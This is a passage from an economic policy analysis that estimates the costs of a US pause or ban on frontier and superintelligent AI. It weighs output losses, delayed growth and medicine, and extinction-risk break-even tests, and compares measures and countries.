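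| 3% | $4.7 trillion | $21 trillion | $82 trillion |
| 7% | $3.0 trillion | $12 trillion | $24 trillion |

The results are proportional to the probability of a surge, so lowering it from 10 to 1 per cent divides them all by ten. Raising the discount rate from 2 to 7 per cent cuts the cost of a two-year delay by a little over 40 per cent and that of a permanent loss by more than 80 per cent. At a 3 per cent discount rate, losing the gain permanently costs about 17 times as much as a two-year delay, so treating a two-year pause as a permanent loss greatly overstates its cost.

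All these amounts are far larger than the earlier productivity estimates. In the middle case, falling behind for three years costs about $150 billion in total. At a 3 per cent discount rate, delaying the surge by three years would have the same expected cost if the surge had only about a 0.2 per cent chance of happening. For anyone who thinks a surge is more likely than that, the delay would make up most of the expected cost of a halt, provided that the halt delays the surge by the full three years.

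The delay might be shorter than the halt, because if other countries carried on, the surge could begin abroad and Americans could buy much of what it produced. The calculation also counts every extra dollar as equally valuable, although people who are already rich gain less from more money. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, an extra $33 trillion is worth only about $23 trillion, counting each dollar at its value to people with today's incomes.

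A pause meant only to delay the gains from AI can also cause some of them to be lost. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are hard to change once a government has committed to them, and suggest that overregulation of nuclear power led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. The Sanders–Casar pause has no end date, so it carries more of this risk than a pause that expires unless Congress renews it.

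### Jones on growth and extinction

*The AI Dilemma* asks how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify. In its simplest version, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can switch the AI off at any time, which ends both the growth and the danger.

In Jones's model, each further year of AI development brings 10 per cent more consumption and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. Continuing is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts with a ratio of six, which rises as people get richer because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose.

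How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly welfare rises with consumption. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times as high and the cumulative chance of extinction is one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster, at a rate economists often assume, society should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the cumulative chance of extinction is about 4 per cent.

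Jones finds, however, that fairly large risks can be worth taking when AI also lowers ordinary death rates, because the gain is then extra years of life, which don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

In his next paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given. He starts with a short calculation. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger would arrive within 10 to 20 years, spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year to remove it could be reasonable. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

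Spending might not remove the whole risk, so his main equation allows for how well it works:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of GDP that society should spend on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk of extinction. The effectiveness of the spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If η is 0.01, δ is 1 per cent and v is 180, the right side is 1.8 per cent.

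A fuller version of the model gives larger numbers. Its baseline assumes a 1 per cent risk over ten years, half of which could be removed by spending money. It also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, placing no value on future generations. Spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year was justified in 65 per cent of the runs. Spending nothing was best in 33 per cent, mostly where the risk was tiny or hard to reduce. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP across the runs, and giving modest weight to future generations raised the average to 18.4 per cent.

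These results, from the March 2025 version of the paper, seem inconsistent with its valuation of the risk. Jones calculates that eliminating all the removable risk is worth 60 per cent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs 158 per cent of one year's GDP, and in the model it eliminates only two thirds of that risk. The model appears to mix its units, because it measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending over a ten-year period, when people consume ten times as much as in one year. Correcting this lowers the best level of spending in the baseline to zero.

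Spending can still be worthwhile, but only at a higher risk of extinction. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the threshold is about 2.4 per cent, and at a risk of 5 per cent the best amount to spend is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. His opening calculation is unaffected because it spreads the cost over the years correctly.

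### Lives lost to slower medicine

A halt could also delay treatments that would save lives. About 170,000 people die every day worldwide, and a sufficiently capable AI might find treatments for the diseases that kill most of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that developing even a very dangerous technology could therefore be worth the risk for people now alive. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for a fatal disease.

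His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. With superintelligent medicine, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97 per cent. If the medicine added only 20 years, x would have to be below 33 per cent.

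Average life expectancy can favour launching even at a 97 per cent risk of immediate death for everyone, because the remaining 3 per cent is a chance of a very long life. Few people would accept that bet for themselves. Bostrom accounts for this in later versions of the model by giving extra years less weight the longer a life already is, which makes the best launch date later.

He also compares launching at once with waiting for safety research. He assumes people have 40 years left to live, so about 2.5 per cent of them die in each year of waiting. If the risk from AI is 20 per cent, waiting another year is worthwhile only when research lowers that risk by at least about 2 percentage points. The best delay is usually under ten years, but it is longer when the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. Discounting future years at 3 per cent also lengthens the best delay, unless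 life after superintelligence would be much better than life today.

Bostrom thinks any pause should generally come late, after developers can build human-level AI but before they release it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest then, because researchers could study the actual system and use it in their work. If he is right, an earlier national halt would improve safety less for each year of delay. However, a late pause depends on developers recognising when to stop and doing so despite fierce competition.

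In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent". A commenter in the paper's LessWrong discussion objected more narrowly that its calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem and has almost no relevance for policy. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the paper's viewpoint as the whole truth, but that it could be one part of a more complex view. When he posted the paper online, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and stressed that he had left out the effect on future generations. That omission is large because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a delay of a few years would not.

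The medical cost of a halt is easier to bound for one country. About three million Americans die each year. If there is a 10 per cent chance that AI would lead to treatments that prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would result in 150,000 additional expected deaths, a loss of $1.5 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million. The figure would be lower if agencies counted years of life instead of lives, because most people who die are old. It would also be lower if Americans could use treatments discovered abroad.

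### The break-even test for one country

The test for a unilateral halt is

net benefit = fall in risk × value of avoiding the harm − cost

A halt breaks even when the fall in risk equals the cost of the halt divided by the value of avoiding the harm. If the harm is the death of everyone in the United States, about 340 million lives valued at $10 million each, avoiding it is worth $3,400 trillion, roughly a hundred times yearly US GDP.

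The table uses three levels of cost. The lowest adds the middle-case productivity loss from a three-year halt to the net loss from cancelled investment. The second is a rough ten-year total on the same basis. The highest is the cost of delaying a 10 per cent chance of a surge by ten years, discounted at 3 per cent. The last two columns give the share of the total risk that the halt would have to remove.

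| Cost of the halt | Break-even fall in risk | Share of a 1% risk | Share of a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 trillion | 0.006 percentage points | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| $2 trillion | 0.06 points | 6% | 1.2% |
| $21 trillion | 0.6 points | 62% | 12% |

A short halt therefore passes the test if it removes even a tiny share of a 1 per cent risk. If a crash in share prices added $400 billion to its cost, the break-even reduction in risk would rise to only about 0.02 percentage points. A halt that delayed a 10 per cent chance of a surge by ten years would need to remove most of a 1 per cent risk. If the country lost that 10 per cent chance for good, at a cost of $82 trillion, the halt would have to lower the risk by 2.4 points, which is impossible if the whole risk is 1 per cent.

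These thresholds depend on the value placed on a life. At a quarter of the American value, which is close to the British one, the required fall in risk is four times as large. Discounting at 3 per cent a year raises the thresholds by about a third if the catastrophe would come in ten years. For a disaster that killed 1 per cent of Americans rather than all of them, the required fall in its probability is a hundred times as large, or 0.6 percentage points even at the lowest cost. Counting the lives of foreigners would lower the thresholds sharply.

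The harder number to find is how far one country's halt lowers the risk. It can be written as

fall in risk = total risk × the country's share of it × (1 − the part that returns elsewhere)

Suppose the total risk is 1 per cent and American developers account for 60 per cent of it. If they halt, but foreign developers eventually build what the Americans would have built and so restore 80 per cent of the American share, the total risk falls by 0.12 percentage points. That would justify the two lower costs in the table but not the highest. If the total risk is 5 per cent, it falls by 0.6 points, which is roughly enough to justify the highest cost. All of these shares are assumptions.

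The part of the risk that returns elsewhere can be larger than leakage, because it includes the danger from work that foreign developers had already planned. If they would have reached superintelligence a few years later anyway, an American halt would only postpone the risk, unless safety researchers or diplomats used the extra time well. Risk could even rise if the developers who took the lead were more careless. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would lower the long-term risk, since authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research. If they are right, a halt fails the test however little it costs and however highly the country values its people's lives.

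### Whether such numbers should guide the law

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis think even rough estimates discipline governments. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that decades of published analyses gave Congress, judges and the public a structured way to criticise regulations. It objects that the Trump administration has kept the order requiring these analyses but weakened it with another that tells agencies to repeal ten rules for every new one. Under that policy, an agency could struggle to introduce an AI rule even if its benefits clearly exceeded its costs.

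Others doubt that arithmetic can settle such questions. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) raises the possibility that combining measured and unmeasured effects is basically a value judgment for the president and his appointees, and suggests that analysts can help with break-even analysis. A break-even figure shows officials how strongly they would have to believe in a danger to justify the cost, but not whether that belief is reasonable.

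Winter and Bullock see no scientifically certain way to determine whether the benefits of transformative AI outweigh its risks. Some scholars would forbid the technology because they think even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite gain. Winter and Bullock reply that the gains might be infinite too, since powerful AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They would rather governments avoid strict limits for now and spend heavily on the staff, information and legal powers needed to regulate later. But this approach also depends on a guess about how likely governments are to recognise the danger in time to use those powers.

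The numbers are most useful for identifying what people disagree about. If two people accept the $10 million value of a life and the $0.2 trillion cost of a three-year halt, but one thinks foreign developers would recreate all of the risk and the other thinks they would recreate half, they can reach opposite conclusions that more precise GDP estimates would not reconcile.

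## How the cost changes with the ban's scope, its length and the country

Most of the estimates so far are for an American halt on frontier training. The table below compares that halt with one wider measure, a moratorium on AI data centres, and two narrower ones: a permanent ban on superintelligence alone, and the same ban with licences for frontier training.

To avoid double counting, the table leaves out taxes and includes the output lost when shareholders spend less instead of the fall in share prices. For the pause, the first-year total includes the useful work that researchers and chips stop doing, and the third-year total includes the better models that work would have produced. Adding the two totals would therefore count the research twice.

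| Lost American output, $ billion a year | Superintelligence ban alone | Ban with licences | Pause above 10^25 | Data-centre moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First year** | | | | |
| Cancelled orders and research | 0–6 | 0–57 | 4–154 | 52–168 |
| Lower household spending | 0–72 | 0–137 | 43–202 | 43–202 |
| Researchers in less productive jobs | none | none | 0–5 | none |
| Profit on exports | none | none | none | 12–29 |
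| Total | 0–78 | 0–194 | 47–361 | 107–399 |
| Share of GDP | 0–0.2% | 0–0.6% | 0.1–1.1% | 0.3–1.2% |
| **Third year** | | | | |
| Older models | 0–66 | 3–132 | 18–396 | 15–198 |
| Missing computing capacity for users | none | none | none | 107–160 |
| Profit on exports | none | 0–22 | 11–22 | 12–29 |
| Total | 0–66 | 3–154 | 29–418 | 134–387 |
| Share of GDP | 0–0.2% | 0–0.5% | 0.1–1.3% | 0.4–1.2% |

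The first row subtracts the other work that builders and engineers would find. They would find more at full employment (the low figures) than in a slump (the high figures). The second row assumes that the S&P 500 falls by up to 10 per cent under the ban, up to 19 per cent with licences, and 10 to 28 per cent under the other two measures. The estimates assume that lower interest rates will have restored household spending by the third year.

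Using older models costs the country $10 billion to $132 billion a year for each year it falls behind. The pause leaves it 1.8 to 3 years behind by the third year. Licences cause a delay of 3 to 12 months that does not grow. American developers could still lose their foreign customers, because a 12-month delay is longer than their four-month lead over open-weight models. The superintelligence ban delays development by up to six months if developers stay well clear of the legal limit.

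A data-centre moratorium would slow progress without stopping it. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by almost two thirds each year, and the stock of AI chips has been tripling each year. If the stock of chips stopped growing but algorithms kept improving, progress would continue at about half its old pace, leaving the country about a year and a half behind after three years.

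The moratorium is the most expensive measure in the first year because it stops all AI data-centre construction, including half-finished projects. The bill, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would also ban exports of chips for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, which few if any countries have. If a tenth to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre sales go to countries without such laws, it would lose $12–29 billion of profit a year.

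Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over its life. At that rate, delaying 20 gigawatts of projects by a year would cost their owners about $100 billion. Furman's simulation of a sudden end to the boom lowered growth by half a percentage point in the first year, which is also within the range for the moratorium.

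The Sanders–Casar bill would fall in the table's third column at first, then in the second once the new department was issuing licences. If the courts read its precursor clause harshly, the cost could exceed every figure in the table, because companies would have to withdraw models that people already use. Americans spend about $81 billion a year with OpenAI and Anthropic. If the proportions in the earlier pricing example hold, losing those models without a substitute would cost users and developers about $73 billion a year, plus $22 billion of profit on foreign sales.

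### Is a narrow ban cheap?

Supporters of a narrow ban can point out that nobody yet uses superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $135 billion a year, all of it from models below that level. Tool AI would also stay legal. If no developer would have built superintelligence within three years even without a ban, a well-drafted ban would cost almost nothing in that time.

Investors may see it differently, because they are paying for much more than current profits. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that Anthropic expected an operating profit of about $559 million on second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion. Four such quarters would produce $2.2 billion in profit, which would be worth about $42 billion at 19 times profit, the typical multiple for the broader share index. Anthropic raised almost twice that in November by selling only some of its shares.

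Those hopes need not depend on superintelligence, though. Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled in a quarter. If it earned a 25 per cent margin on $65 billion of yearly revenue, it would be worth about $500 billion at the price-to-earnings ratio of a typical AI share. Silicon Continent doubts that margins will grow so easily, because developers have to spend their earnings on the next training run to stay ahead. Nobody has worked out how much of the share price reflects hopes of superintelligence rather than ordinary growth, so the table allows for a fall of between zero and 10 per cent.

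The definition of superintelligence could also widen a narrow ban in practice. Gizmodo calls the term nebulous. The early summary by Sanders and Casar covered any system that someone could "easily" modify to match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might include a model that is harmless as sold. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. A company that advertises its product this way would have trouble arguing in court that the product fell far short of the ban's limit.

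When penalties are severe, such doubts can lead developers to abandon work that is probably legal. Suppose a developer expects a $50 million profit from a new model that its lawyers consider legal, but sees a 2 per cent chance that a court will disagree and dissolve the company. If the company is worth $5 billion, the expected loss is $100 million, so the developer drops the model. The Blaze's *Bern notice*, an opinion piece written before the bill's text was available, adds that officials with so much discretion could restrict lawful work or favour companies with political connections. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by letting developers ask for a binding ruling before they start.

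A compute threshold is much clearer, but it applies to more models every year. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, apparently as of mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. With steady growth, there would be roughly 50 to 90 by the end of 2026. These counts are worldwide and include many models that are no longer near the frontier.

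Raising the threshold tenfold would give lawmakers only about another year and a half. Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, close to the earlier count for 10^25, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The new department could raise the threshold every year, but if it did not, the licensing system would gradually expand to cover ordinary business software.

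### Marcus's objection and the sponsors' case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but he opposes the Sanders-Casar bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, argues that a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI is too broad and would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also thinks the bill underestimates how hard it is to measure AI's abilities, and that authoritarian officials could exploit its rules.

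ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects more broadly that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. This is a stronger argument against the pause, which would also stop ordinary improvements, than against the ban on superintelligence.

The sponsors base their case on danger. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, says the aim is to stop companies "from building machines humans cannot control". According to Axios, Sanders argues that the leaders of these companies admit they are losing control. But the findings in his moratorium bill quote two of those leaders, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, as willing to slow down if others did too, which shows why some of them would object to a unilateral halt.

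The permanence that Marcus objects to affects the cost more than the table suggests. A superintelligence ban is the cheapest of the four measures in its first three years. But if a surge in growth requires superintelligence, a permanent ban could become the most expensive, because the country would miss the surge entirely instead of getting it later.

Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre that would allow more powerful systems once their developers could show an independent authority, with high assurance, that the systems were under control. If developers met that standard, the country would have delayed the surge instead of losing it. If they never did, the country would bear the same cost and get the same protection as under a permanent ban. Congress could also repeal a permanent ban, but while it was in force companies would have less reason to pay for safety research, because that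 research might never earn them permission.

### Six months, two years or for good

The next table compares American pauses of three different lengths. It assumes that foreign progress slows to half the previous worldwide pace and that catching up takes the United States as long as the pause did.

| | Six months | Two years | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 | 2% | 7% | 19% |
| American position against open-weight models at the end | 1 month ahead | 8 months behind | falls further behind |
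| Total output lost to older models, middle case | $8 billion | $130 billion | $1–38 trillion |
| Expected cost of delaying or losing a 10% chance of a surge | $1.2 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $82 trillion |

The first two share-price figures are based on AI profits arriving late but otherwise unchanged. If investors want a return of 8 per cent a year, profits that arrive two years late are worth 14 per cent less, and AI companies make up half of the index. McCluskey's model gives much larger falls because he expects strict regulation to continue after the pause. A short pause therefore costs shareholders little only if they believe that it will end and that companies can then return to full speed.

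The cost of a permanent pause depends on how far imported models let the country keep up. If they keep it just one year behind, it loses $33 billion a year, a present value of $1.1 trillion at a 3 per cent discount rate. If it falls a further year behind every year, the present value of the loss is $38 trillion. The larger figure assumes that AI goes on adding 0.1 per cent to GDP every year for ever, whereas Arnon expects the gains to fade.

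### When a lead becomes lasting

A country that restarts eight months behind might catch up, or its rival's lead might keep growing. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models what separates these outcomes. It follows a leader and a follower whose AI can replace human workers completely. In the simplest version, two gaps between them change as follows:

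change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

Deployment means how widely the economy uses AI. The numbers a and d are negative when imitation closes the gaps. The numbers b and c measure how much each gap widens the other. Developers learn from wide use how to improve their models (b), and better models attract more users (c). An early lead fades if a + d is negative and a × d is greater than b × c. For example, if a and d are both −0.2 and b and c are both 0.1, the lead fades because 0.04 is greater than 0.01. If b and c are both 0.9, with a and d unchanged, b × c is 0.81 and the lead grows without limit.

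Sytsma ran a fuller model 4,000 times with different inputs, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start. A longer head start mainly widened the gap. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in about 42 per cent of runs with a 3-month head start and 60 per cent of runs with a 24-month one.

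These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so in about five eighths of the runs a technology lead reinforced itself from the start, as it might if AI sped up AI research. Those runs produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. In runs where the lead grew but did not reach a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

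In the model, the length of a halt seems to matter less than whether AI research has started to accelerate itself. If it hasn't, a country could probably stop for two years and recover, but if it has, even a short halt could give a rival a lasting advantage, and reacting late would do little good. Sytsma tested a late reaction in which the follower waits until the leader is five times as rich, then restricts the leader's access to chips, investment and technology. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 12 per cent of the cases where AI research accelerated itself and 93 per cent of the cases where it didn't.

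A law that let training resume as soon as a foreign developer caught up would limit this danger better than one that required a new vote in Congress. However, Sytsma assumes that developers can control their systems, and supporters of a halt doubt this. A rival that accelerated and lost control would gain no lasting advantage.

### The price of returning

Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates in *The Moonshot* (2026) that it would cost a group of democracies about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier developer almost from nothing. Roughly $275–300 billion would pay for 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the data centres to house them, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. Another $25 billion would buy about half of the members' existing AI industry. He expects the total to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

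Leicht calls the $500 billion a rough approximation and says his figures for chips and data centres could be off by a lot. He wrote the essay in June, just after the American government cut off Fable 5, partly to show sceptics how much a serious attempt would require. If the project succeeded, the governments would not lose all the money, because they would own a valuable company.

The United States would pay much less to return after a short pause, because it would still have the buildings, most of the chips and many of the researchers. If foreign progress halved, the cost of catching up might rise at half Leicht's rate, or $50 billion for every six months, reaching $200 billion after two years. Spending that money would shorten the time the country used older models, so it would partly replace the losses in the table.

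After ten years, most of the advantage of having been first would be gone, because the chips would be obsolete and the best researchers would have moved on. At Leicht's full rate, entering the field would by then cost $2.5 trillion, although nobody can predict chip prices that far ahead. Congress could make re-entry cheaper by letting developers keep small teams and run experiments below the threshold, but those teams would also make the ban easier to break.

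### Which country halts

The United States has by far the most to lose, because it has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). The other G7 countries together have about 7 per cent of the US capacity, and China has 21 per cent of it. An American halt would therefore stop most of the world's frontier work, at least at first.

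China's ability to take over is harder to judge. Brookings (2026) cites an estimate that private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times as high in the United States as in China, but the Chinese figure leaves out much of the state funding. The *Blueprint* projected that American companies would spend only about three times as much as China on AI infrastructure that year.

Frontier AI work in Britain is more research than large training runs. If a British ban moved 2,000 researchers from work worth $600,000 a year each to work worth $200,000, the loss would be $800 million a year, or about 0.02 per cent of British GDP. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could continue the work in California, so Britain would keep its access to new models, but the ban would do very little to reduce the risk from them.

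An American halt could hurt Britain much more than a British one. If the damage in the Bank of England's crash scenario shrinks in proportion to the fall in share prices, a 28 per cent fall in American shares would lower British GDP by about 1.4 percentage points.

A country with little frontier training, such as Australia, would lose almost nothing by banning it. It would give up the chance to host a project like Leicht's, but it could still build data centres that run finished models. Losing access to foreign AI would do it much more harm. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. In a $2 trillion economy, a law that kept companies one year behind the best foreign models would cost about $2 billion a year in the middle case. Such a country should therefore be careful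 about copying the American bill, which would restrict deploying models as well as training them.

Taiwan and South Korea could also stop their own frontier training at little cost, since they earn far more from supplying other countries' developers. American law poses the main risk to them. If data centres buy three quarters of the AI hardware that Taiwan sells to the United States, a moratorium would put exports worth about 10 per cent of Taiwan's GDP at risk. The pause would put 2 per cent at risk in its middle case and 6 per cent in its high case. South Korea's memory makers would probably recover sooner, because they could switch back to ordinary chips.
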